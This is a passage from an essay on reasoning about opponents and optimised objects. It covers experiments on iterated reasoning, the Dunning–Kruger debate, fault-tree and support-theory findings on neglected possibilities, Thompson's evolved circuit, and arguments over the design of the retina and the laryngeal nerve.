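To separate people's own reasoning ability from their opinion of others' reasoning, an experimenter can give them an opponent whose reasoning they have no grounds to doubt. Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, did this with 269 participants and the dirty faces game. Each player is an X or an O and sees everyone's type except his own. All players know there is at least one X. In every turn, each player declares himself an X or an O, or says he doesn't know, and then learns what the others answered. A player who sees no X knows at once that he is the X. A player who sees exactly one X has to wait a turn. If that X doesn't declare himself,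 he must see another X, who can only be the waiting player. Each further X in view requires another step of the same reasoning.

The participants played this game both with other people and with an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm always reasoned correctly and assumed that they did too. If they held back because they didn't trust human players to draw the right conclusions, they should have reasoned further with the algorithm. Grehl and Tutić concluded that such beliefs were "completely irrelevant" to how far people reasoned in this game. They also found people worse at this kind of reasoning than earlier researchers had.

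That result counts against the objection in a logic puzzle, which has one correct answer, but it counts for less in the guessing game, where predicting other people's mistakes is most of the skill. Experiments that vary how able the opponent seems suggest that both explanations are partly right. According to a review of this work, *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues, 2025), experiments by Agranov and colleagues and by Alaoui and Penta show that players with enough cognitive skill adjust how far they think to the level they expect of their opponent. Jin's experiments, however, suggest that a notable proportion of players can't think any further when they face a highly sophisticated opponent. Alaoui and Penta's model allows for both results, because how far a player thinks depends on the stakes, the effort another step takes and his beliefs about his opponent,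 up to a limit that none of these can raise.

Practice against an able opponent helps some people more than others. Zonca and colleagues had 244 students play against a computer that always chose the equilibrium strategy, and after each game showed some of them what the computer had done. Only students who scored high on a test of reflective thinking learned to consider what their opponent expected them to do. Even these students sometimes misapplied a procedure that had worked in one type of game to games with a different structure.

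*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a game based on rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent has mostly been playing paper, a level-1 player expects more paper and plays scissors. A level-2 player expects the scissors and plays rock. Some of the 553 participants faced purpose-built programs (not language models) that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. The participants could not tell these programs from human players. More than 95% adapted to their opponents to some extent, and about 80% did so successfully at all three levels, though they scored lower against opponents that reasoned at higher levels.

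Adapting was easier for the participants in this experiment than it would be for the general. They saw the result of every round, so they had 40 chances to notice that their picture of the opponent was wrong. The artificial opponents also never went beyond level 2, while 79% of participants could reason to level 3. The experiment shows that people can adapt to opponents who reason less deeply than they can, but not how well they would do against opponents who reason more deeply.

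### Forgetting that competitors are skilled

People sometimes judge their chances in a contest without considering the competition. In 1999 Camerer and another economist, Dan Lovallo, reported this neglect in market-entry experiments, in which people choose whether to compete. It can mislead even someone who judges his own ability accurately. Suppose a quiz pays the ten best entrants, and a man decides to enter because he gets 80% of the practice questions right. Quizzes tend to attract people who are good at them, so the other entrants may also get about 80% right. If they do, and 30 people enter, his chance of a prize is one in three. He couldn't have predicted his rank from his practice score alone, because it measured only how much he knew.

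Neglecting other people's skill can also make people underrate themselves. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning mention that people who can't do something at all, such as translate Slovenian proverbs, tend if anything to rate themselves below their peers. They notice that they can't do it and forget that hardly anyone else can either. So this neglect doesn't always lead people to underrate an opponent, and it makes them overconfident mainly on tasks that feel easy.

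People can overestimate their chances against a competitor even when they know how skilled that competitor is. Chess organisations publish a rating for every tournament player and update it after each competition. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a survey of 3,088 rated players by Patrick Heck and colleagues. About 60% of them thought their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as thought it too high. Players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating, which two equally rated players can't both do. Because they knew their opponent's rating when they answered, they more likely overestimated themselves than underestimated the opponent.

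### Recognising better work

Someone who underrates an opponent might correct the mistake after seeing what the opponent can do, but only if he can tell good work from bad. The best-known evidence that weak performers have trouble with this comes from the third experiment in Kruger and Dunning (1999), *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. In it, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test and estimated how they had done compared with their classmates. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 10th percentile on average but put their performance at the 61st.

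Several weeks later Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each student marked five classmates' tests, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the class. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom students' marks 0.37 (a perfect marker would get 1, and random marks would average 0). The top students' marks were off by 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom students' by about 3.5.

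All the students then looked at their own tests again and rated themselves a second time. The bottom students had just seen several better tests, but they did not lower their ratings. If anything they raised them slightly, though the change was small enough to be chance. The top students had first put themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th, because they assumed their classmates had found the test as easy as they had. Seeing their classmates' mistakes corrected this assumption, and they raised their ratings.

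Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that in a subject like grammar, recognising a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. They recall the psychologist Richard Nisbett saying of his colleague Amos Tversky that the sooner you realised Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be. On this view, a weak player may take a strong player's best move for an ordinary one or a mistake.

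Another experiment supports the link between knowing a subject and judging work in it. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students a ten-question logic test, on which the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 correct answers. Half the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the other half did an unrelated task. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while those who did the unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

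Kruger and Dunning accept that people can sometimes recognize skill greater than their own. A bad golfer who sees his partner hit a ball 250 yards down the fairway, then hits his own far off course, can easily tell who is better. Basketball coaches understand the game very well and know that they can't dunk. People are most likely to miss superior skill when the quality of the work doesn't show in a visible result. Even in the grammar experiment, the marks that the bottom students gave had some relation to the true scores.

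*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of later research, extends the argument from poor performers to nearly everyone. Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others. Dunning warns that organisations have trouble identifying their best experts, and that asking a crowd can make this worse when too few of its members can spot the best idea. If 10 people out of 100 see that a plan is the best one and the other 90 prefer something more familiar, a vote will reject it. Similarly, a military staff that predicts an enemy's moves by majority opinion risks overruling the one officer who has thought of the right move.

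### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that poor performers greatly overrate themselves, while the best performers slightly underrate themselves. Much of it may come from the way Kruger and Dunning measured it. Fortune (2023) explains this criticism using a test on which the lowest-scoring quarter of students thought they had done better than 62% of test-takers, and the highest-scoring quarter thought they had beaten 68%. By definition, the bottom quarter does better than 12.5% of people on average, so these students overrated themselves by 49.5 percentage points. The top quarter does better than 87.5% on average, so they underrated themselves by 19.5 points.

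Suppose that every student, whatever their ability, guesses that they rank at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter will overrate themselves by 52.5 points on average, and the top quarter will underrate themselves by 22.5. This is close to the pattern in the real data, even though these students are all equally ignorant of where they rank. The pattern requires only that people have a poor idea of their rank and tend to think they are above average. The weakest students make the largest errors because they are furthest from the guess that everyone makes, not because they are worse at judging themselves.

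Statisticians call the first part of this regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Kruger and Dunning expected this objection and replied that regression alone would produce errors of the same size at the top and the bottom, whereas the bottom students' errors were nearly four times as large. But a general tendency to claim to be above average also makes the errors lopsided, as the example of 65 shows. A replication, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), reached this conclusion from new data. The lopsidedness disappeared once the analysis removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency, and none of the other explanations it tested accounted for the errors.

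Kruger and Dunning also replied that regression can't explain why a ten-minute logic lesson would change the weak students' estimates. This is a better argument, but the lesson taught students how to solve the problems they had just answered, so unsurprisingly they could then find their own mistakes. The result shows that knowledge helps people mark their own work, but not that a lack of knowledge produced most of the original 50-point error.

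The criticism does rule out one popular version of the effect, that the least able people are the most confident. Students in the bottom quarter overestimated themselves, but they still gave themselves lower ratings than students in the top quarter gave themselves (62 against 68).

General overconfidence still appears among the chess players, who had years of precise public feedback and could compare themselves with a number instead of guessing at a percentile. Weaker players in that survey were more overconfident than average ones. Some of that could still be regression to the mean, because a player who has had a bad run has a low rating and good reason to expect a higher one. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later. At least 90% of the overconfident players had not reached the rating they thought they deserved.

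The marking experiment also holds up, because it compares students' marks for other people's tests with the true scores and doesn't use their opinions of themselves. This result matters most for judging an opponent, because that requires recognising skill greater than one's own. But it comes from only 36 students marking grammar tests, and the difference between the two groups would be easier to trust if another study had found it with chess games or battle plans.

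## Why possibilities nobody has listed get too little weight

A general who judges his enemy's skill correctly still has to list what the enemy might do. If he is careful, he ends the list with a catch-all entry for anything he didn't think of. Experiments on car trouble and medical diagnosis suggest that people give this entry too little weight, even when the possibilities left off the list are familiar.

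### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons why a car fails to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to sort a system's possible failures into branches. This one had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each led to more specific causes, down to a seat-belt problem in 1974 cars. A seventh entry covered all other problems.

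One group of students saw the whole diagram, and two smaller groups saw versions with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. The students all read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that students who saw the full diagram put, on average, 7.8% of failures under the catch-all and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief together. When those three branches were missing, the catch-all should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. The students gave most of the missing failures to the branches they could see, raising the battery from 26% to 43% and the fuel system from 19% to 31%. They did this even though the instructions they had just read described a driver putting a key in the ignition switch,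 which could have reminded them of ignition failures.

| Who answered | Missing branches | Catch-all with full diagram | Catch-all needed after removal | Catch-all given | Catch-all if they ignored the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

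The last column, calculated from these averages, shows the result if people had completely forgotten the missing branches and divided the 100 failures among the remaining entries in the same proportions as the group with the full diagram. The students in the first row came very close to this result. Those in the second row did a little better, perhaps because a flat battery is hard to forget.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing failures to the catch-all, while students with the same branches missing moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh given these figures, though only 29 mechanics took part. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

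The "needed" figures come from other participants' answers, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. People with the full diagram may have given ignition trouble too much weight because they saw it in print. Even so, what the diagram listed strongly affected how much weight people gave to everything else.

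In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram gave lower estimates of the overall chance of a starting failure than people who saw the full one. A planner with a short list of dangers may therefore underestimate the total danger as well as the share that comes from outside his list.

### Why the catch-all stays too small

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging something likely if examples come easily to mind. A student who reads "battery" remembers flat batteries, but "all other problems" brings no particular example to mind. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar habit among people who live on flood plains. In research by Kates, managers there seemed to worry only about losses no greater than those from the worst recent flood.

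Another reason is that it can be unclear what belongs in the catch-all. Suppose a vandal switches on a car's headlights overnight and drains the battery. A student whose diagram has no mischief branch could reasonably count this as a battery problem and leave it out of the catch-all, even though he hasn't forgotten vandalism.

People might also trust whoever drew the diagram. If a garage prints a checklist with three headings, a customer can sensibly assume that the garage left out only rare problems. If this is the explanation, people who give the catch-all category a low probability are reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

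Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations. They studied availability by observing how people came up with causes of a fault, separately from estimating probabilities. They assessed ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories, and tested credibility by varying the cover story to make the diagram more or less credible. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the designer of a tree couldn't make the causes or categories clear. Participants had definite ideas about what made a fault tree credible, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall in the catch-all.

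This makes the error harder to excuse as reasonable trust in an expert, at least in an experiment. Trust might still matter when an officer reads a list from his own intelligence staff, because he has far more reason to trust it than a volunteer has to trust a cover story.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account of such judgements. In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

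*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* is support. Describing a possibility in parts usually gives it more support than describing it as a whole, although the possibility is the same.

Suppose a man finds his basement flooded. He gives a burst pipe 40 units of support, rain through a window 30, and "anything else" 10, so "anything else" gets 10/80, or 12.5%. Then a neighbour asks what else could have caused the flood. The man thinks of a blocked drain (9 units), a leaking washing machine (8) and groundwater (6), and leaves 5 for anything still unlisted. The causes he had grouped under "anything else" now have 28 units out of 98, or about 29%. The burst pipe falls from 50% to 41%, although he has learned nothing new about the basement.

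Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). They gave 59 hospital physicians the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the physicians estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

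Forgetting could explain this result, since the longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. But it can't easily explain another of the experiments, in which 52 physicians each estimated the probability that a heart-attack patient's survival time would fall within one of four periods. The periods covered every possible outcome, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians wouldn't have needed reminding that a patient who survives this year may die later. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, with each physician giving extra weight to the period they were asked about.

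They also considered whether people overrate whatever a researcher asks about. If so, the probabilities of surviving and of dying in hospital should also add up to more than 100%. Medical students who judged one or the other gave averages of 78% for surviving and 21% for dying, a total of 99%. With only two outcomes, naming one makes the other just as specific, so neither gets extra weight.

Support theory explains the fault-tree results fairly well but not perfectly. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, as the theory predicts. But adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Perhaps a possibility gains more weight from having its own line to fill in than from being one of several examples under a heading.

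### Asking for more causes

If people underrate the catch-all partly because nothing in it comes to mind, listing more causes before estimating its probability may improve their estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend this kind of unpacking, and say that considering the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis separately may reduce overconfidence.

A longer list can also change what people decide to do. In another of their experiments, medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache who had taken steroids for a long time. The description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible and giving either one example (sinusitis) or five. After reading one example, 20% of students would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% after reading five. The experiment doesn't show that the additional scans would have helped.

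The researchers supplied these longer lists, but an observer working alone has to make his own and can add only what he knows and can recall. A mechanic who forgot the ignition system will probably remember it if someone asks him for three more causes. The medieval observer would not think of the air conditioner, however many ways to cool a house he listed. Unpacking therefore works best for possibilities that the observer knows but has not thought of, and he still needs a catch-all at the end of his list.

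Unpacking can also make the catch-all too large. If the man with the flooded basement never gives any cause less than 1%, a list of 60 far-fetched causes will take up at least 60% of the total. It helps to follow Redelmeier and colleagues' advice and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. If he breaks "anything else" into parts, he should also divide the burst pipe into a kitchen pipe, a bathroom pipe and so on. If this raises the pipe's support from 40 to 50, the original catch-all's share falls from 29% to 26%.

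Weak examples can have the opposite effect. Students in another experiment judged "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu or some other natural cause", perhaps because the unlikely examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer. A planner who adds silly ideas to his catch-all category may take it less seriously than before.

### Chance failures and sought ones

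None of these experiments included an opponent, so applying their results to adversaries requires a further argument. If a car owner forgets a branch that causes 1% of starting failures, the mistake will matter in about one failure in 100. But an adversary may look for a possibility that a defender forgot, and can then use it every time.

Imagine a driver who checks everything on his diagram each evening, and suppose that these checks always work. The starting system, ignition and mischief are missing from the diagram, and the estimates of students who saw the full version imply that they cause 39% of failures. Since his checks prevent the rest, 39% of the failures he would otherwise have had still happen. Now a vandal wants to stop the car from starting. He has an 80% chance of discovering which branches the driver doesn't check. If he doesn't discover this, he picks a branch at random,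 choosing each as often as it fails by chance. He succeeds with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.878,

or about 88%. If the driver improves his diagram until it omits only 1% of ordinary failures, he has almost solved his problem with chance failures. But the vandal's probability of success falls only to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 80%. The driver has made his list far more complete without making the remaining gap much harder to find.

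So the rarity of an omitted option protects much better against accidents than against a capable opponent. An uninformed list, like the earlier one of 20 options out of 1,000, will probably omit the best option, and an opponent who can find that option will use it even if nobody has used it before. An observer who estimates the chance of an unlisted attack from the frequency of past attacks can therefore be badly wrong.

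Frequencies also change when people respond to a defence. Slovic and colleagues mention dams and levees that protect against most floods and so encourage people to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before. Someone trying to defeat a defence has a stronger reason than these builders to change his behaviour, so the better a guard secures the front door, the less he can predict about next year's burglaries from last year's.

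The difference between accident and attack is especially large when systems share a weak point. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. If five systems each had a 1% chance of failing, and failed independently, all five would fail together one time in ten billion. The fire showed that this figure would be too low even for accidents, because one event could damage all five. A saboteur who had seen the cables could attack all five systems at once.

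This argument depends on how well the opponent searches. A vandal may also find some branches easier to remember than others and never think of the starter motor. If he grew up with the same cars as the driver, they may well forget the same things. Searching also takes time and carries a risk of being caught, so many burglars will try the obvious door. In the calculation, if the vandal never discovers the unchecked branches, he succeeds 39% of the time with the original diagram and 1% of the time with the improved one, the same as chance.

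People might also be more careful when they know they have an opponent. The students had no particular reason to suspect that someone had removed half the diagram, while a guard knows that somebody may be looking for what he missed. He could therefore give the catch-all more weight than they did, but he still wouldn't know which door he had forgotten.

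## Reading an optimised thing as though a person had designed it

An observer who has to explain an existing object can take it apart, unlike the guard. To work out what each part is for, people usually imagine that they built the object themselves and ask why they would have put the part there. This works well for clocks and tractors, but with the products of evolution or a computer search, it can lead them to dismiss a part that matters or invent a purpose for one that has none.

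### Paley and the eye

The English clergyman William Paley made the best-known case for reading nature as the work of a designer. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007), a chapter on how Darwin answered him, quotes the opening of Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802), in which a man crossing a heath finds a watch. Paley argued that a stone might have lain there for ever, but the watch has parts that work together to produce a regular motion, and it would not tell the time if their shapes or positions were different. He called this fit between parts "relation" and took it as proof of a designer wherever he found it.

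Paley was wrong about the designer, but he got a good deal right about function. An eye under water needs a more strongly curved lens than an eye in air, and he pointed out that a fish's lens is much rounder than a land animal's. He also told of an optician who wanted to stop telescope lenses from putting coloured edges on things. The optician studied the eye, decided that it avoided these edges by combining substances that bend light by different amounts, and corrected the telescope by combining different kinds of glass. His telescope worked, although the human eye leaves much of this colour error uncorrected.

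Darwin enjoyed reading Paley as a student. He kept Paley's observation that organs suit their tasks, but explained it by natural selection instead of a designer. Biologists could still ask what an eye is for without supposing that anyone had intended it. They had less reason to ask how they would have built one themselves, because natural selection doesn't work the way an engineer does.

### Habits that a search does not share

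*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains why engineers design circuits as they do. A person designing a circuit on paper can't keep track of every electrical interaction between every piece of metal and silicon, so they break the circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts affect one another, and do the same again at each higher level.

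Several habits follow from this, and people expect to see them in anything that works:

- Engineers divide a machine into separate modules, so that a fault in a car's radio doesn't affect its brakes.
- They usually give each part one main job, so that they can change it without upsetting others.
- They connect parts at a few agreed points, such as a plug and socket, so that nobody needs to know what happens on the other side.
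- They avoid relying on side effects such as stray heat or electrical interference, and try to suppress them.

A search that scores only the finished product need not follow the conventions of human designers. Suppose a program is designing a lamp with a cooling fan. In one design, heat from the bulb bends a metal strip, which switches on the fan. This design scores as well as one with a proper thermostat and uses fewer parts. An engineer would probably reject it because the fan would stop working if somebody fitted a cooler bulb. The program will keep it unless its tests include a change of bulb.

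Not everything a search produces will look strange. Hearts and kidneys, for example, are separate enough for surgeons to transplant them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, which criticises arguments from the number of possible designs, Gyges points out that a search usually moves in small steps from things that already work. Human hands and feet have much the same bones in different arrangements, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar. An observer who knows an object's ancestors can therefore predict a lot about it. But such predictions rely on the object's history, and an engineer starting afresh might have built something quite different.

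### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what circuit a search would produce if it didn't have to follow an engineer's rules. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, each connected to its four neighbours, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits specified what these 100 cells did and where they sent their signals.

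The task was to tell apart two tones, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this trivial, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of a tone lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The cells therefore had to measure intervals tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer than their own reaction time, and Thompson reports that many people thought this was impossible.

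The search started from 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the other 49, the computer favoured high-scoring strings as parents, usually joined parts of two of them, and altered an average of 2.7 bits.

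None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone, though it still copied the 10 kHz tone. At generation 2,800, the only remaining fault was rapid flickering on one tone, and from about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no faults on his oscilloscope. He let the search run to generation 5,000. It took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent running the tests, which took five seconds each, and he worked on something else in the meantime.

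Thompson writes that some of the outputs along the way would look absurd to a digital designer. Digital designers make sure that every cell settles at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson's search had no such rule, so it could also use those voltages and the exact timing of the signals.

He then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and left them fixed if the circuit worked no worse. Thompson had to do part of this by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, because some cells had effects too small for the program to detect. He found that the circuit needed 32 of its 100 cells. Several of these had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse, although no neighbouring cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these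 cells influenced others through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

Later analysis explained some of this. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and they seem to adjust very small delays. The main timing mechanism is stranger. When the input goes high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state within tens of nanoseconds and appears to do nothing until the input drops, but within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips did this. The analysts guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge while the input was high, but they couldn't confirm it.

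Someone who assumed an engineer had designed the circuit would cross out the unconnected cells in the wiring diagram, as the explorer might dismiss the grey block in the alien machine. This would be a mistake, and nothing in the diagram would reveal it.

The engineer's rules do bring benefits that this search did not select for. The circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range of about 10°C used during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output occasionally flickered to the wrong voltage. When he loaded the best circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. A conventional digital circuit tolerates small differences like these. Thompson thinks it is reasonable to claim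 that his circuit needs much less silicon than a human's design would, but he concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

### Orgel's second rule

Biologists had a saying about such surprises well before Thompson's experiment: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." This is the second of two rules about evolution from Leslie Orgel, a British chemist who studied the origins of life. People quote it more often than the first, which is that whenever a natural process is too slow or inefficient, a protein will evolve to improve it.

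The memoir *Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013) traces the rules to experiments that made molecules evolve in a test tube. In one, Orgel and the biologist Sol Spiegelman worked with the RNA of a virus (RNA is a chemical relative of DNA) and an enzyme that copies it. They added ethidium bromide, which wedges itself into the RNA and interferes with copying. At a concentration of 60 micromolar, the enzyme could not copy the original RNA. The evolved RNA multiplied readily at 100 micromolar. It had also come to depend on the ethidium bromide, and multiplied most efficiently when the chemical was present.

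Dunitz and Joyce take the second rule to mean that evolution's course is hard to predict, let alone outwit. They connect it with what researchers say when an attempt to evolve a useful molecule goes wrong, "You get what you select for." A researcher as clever as evolution would always know which test to set to get the molecule he wanted.

Natural selection doesn't think, so "cleverer" can only describe its results. Under the rule, a biologist who can see no use for a structure should suspect his own search before he calls the structure useless. People sometimes wrongly quote the rule as if it meant that a use must exist.

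### Is the retina badly designed?

For a long time biologists treated the human retina as a standard example of bad design. In vertebrates, the cells that detect light (photoreceptors) are at the back of the retina and face away from the light, which must pass through several layers of nerve cells, and past blood vessels, to reach them. Octopuses and squid have eyes much like ours, but their photoreceptors face forwards. In *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design* (2009), the science writer Ed Yong judges the human eye as a designer's work, calling the arrangement a major structural flaw and saying that an eye like ours is the last thing a designer would come up with.

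By then, however, biologists had discovered that the retina has a way of getting light through those layers. Long support cells called Müller cells run from the retina's front surface to the photoreceptors. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, reported that these cells carry light much as optical fibres do.

Labin, Safuri and colleagues, in *Müller cells separate between wavelengths to improve day vision*, calculated what this does for human sight. The front end of each Müller cell is a funnel about 12 micrometres wide. Behind it are one cone, a photoreceptor that people use in daylight, and about 15 rods, which work in dim light. In their model, the cell sends green and red light to the cone and lets more of the blue light leak out to the rods, which respond to it better. Cones sensitive to red and green absorb about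 7.5 times as much light as they would if it spread evenly, and blue-sensitive cones about four times as much, while the rods absorb only about 20% less.

The researchers did not measure these gains in people. When they shone light through retinas from five guinea pigs, the light separated by colour much as their model of the guinea-pig retina predicted. Each Müller cell led to a single cone, and at least 89% of the cones had a Müller cell.

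These results show that the front layers do more than obstruct light. But the calculation compares a retina with light guides to one without them, not our retina to one whose photoreceptors face forwards. Much of the gain comes from collecting light over a wide area and sending it to one cone, and a forward-facing retina could presumably do this too, with something like a small lens in front of each cone.

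In *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, Lents (2023) accepts that vertebrate eyes are in many ways more advanced than those of octopuses, but argues that many of the advanced features evolved to make up for the retina facing the wrong way. One is the tapetum, the mirror behind the retina that makes a cat's eyes shine in headlights. It reflects light that the photoreceptors missed back through them, giving them a second chance to detect it. Vertebrates have evolved a tapetum dozens of times, in different tissues and from different materials. Octopuses and squid have never evolved one, although many live in the same murky water as fish that have it. In jumping spiders, the secondary eyes have backward-facing photoreceptors and often a tapetum, while the principal eyes have forward-facing photoreceptors and never a tapetum.

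This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than "dozens of times" makes it sound. All vertebrates inherited their backward-facing retina from a common ancestor, so their many mirrors show that mirrors are useful in the dark, but not that the retina's direction is the reason. The claim about direction depends on the contrast with octopuses and with the spiders' principal eyes. The spiders use those eyes to see fine detail, and a mirror tends to blur an image, so those eyes might lack one whichever way their photoreceptors faced. Lents proposes a direct test: graft a tapetum onto an octopus or squid retina and see whether the retina detects more light.

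Baden and Nilsson argue in *Is our retina really upside down?* that the vertebrate arrangement has many benefits, some of which might never have appeared if eyes had started out the other way round. One claimed benefit is that it saves space, which matters most in small eyes. Another is that the photoreceptors touch the layer of pigmented cells behind them. According to *Macular Pigment and Its Contribution to Vision*, this layer supplies them with nutrients, restores the molecule that light has altered, and recycles worn-out material. The photoreceptors are so active that they have to renew their light-sensitive ends completely every ten days.

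The octopus eye is also a less direct comparison than it looks. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* notes that an octopus's retina consists mainly of photoreceptors, which send their signals to large lobes of the brain for processing. A vertebrate retina does some of the processing itself. An engineer who turned our photoreceptors round would still have to find somewhere to put the nerve cells that do this processing and some way to keep the photoreceptors supplied.

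The layers in front probably do some harm. *Biophysical Properties of Optogenetic Tools and Their Application for Vision Restoration Approaches* notes that light passes through the whole retina everywhere except at the fovea, the small central spot where human vision is sharpest. If the layers did no harm, there would be little reason for them to be out of the way there. The anatomist Andreas Reichenbach has defended the retina in an article subtitled "No flaw of nature", but in Science News' *Fiber optics in mammals' eyes separate colors* he calls the light guides "a very special problem nicely solved", and so concedes that there was a problem. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) examines whether the backward-facing retina was an unavoidable result of the way eyes first formed.

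The people who called the retina's design incompetent underestimated it, because they saw the layers in front of the photoreceptors and didn't think of a way for light to get past them. Vertebrates might still see better with photoreceptors facing forwards. The light guides don't settle that, since natural selection could have produced them as part of a good arrangement or as a repair to a bad one.

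### A nerve that takes the long way round

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a better example of bad design. It controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it branches off a larger nerve in the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart, and runs back up the neck to the voice box. In a giraffe, this detour adds several metres.

The nerve's route is inherited from fish, in which the corresponding nerve passes behind an artery on its short way to one of the gills. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and their hearts moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down too. At each stage, a slightly longer nerve did little harm, while moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a large change in how the embryo develops.

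A rare variation in people supports this account. The nerve on the right side normally loops under a different artery. In fewer than one person in 100, that artery develops abnormally and doesn't hold the nerve down, so the nerve runs almost straight to the voice box. These people can generally speak normally, so the voice box doesn't need the detour. The nerve also sends small branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way, but it could reach them without looping under an artery.

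An engineer would reroute the nerve in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses some standard results from population genetics to show why natural selection often can't make such improvements. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring is a very good one, yet it has only about a 6% chance of spreading. Usually it dies out by bad luck while few animals carry it. If it does spread, the average number of generations it takes to reach the whole population is

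2 ln(*N*) / *s*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage. For 100,000 animals and an advantage of 3%, that is 768 generations.

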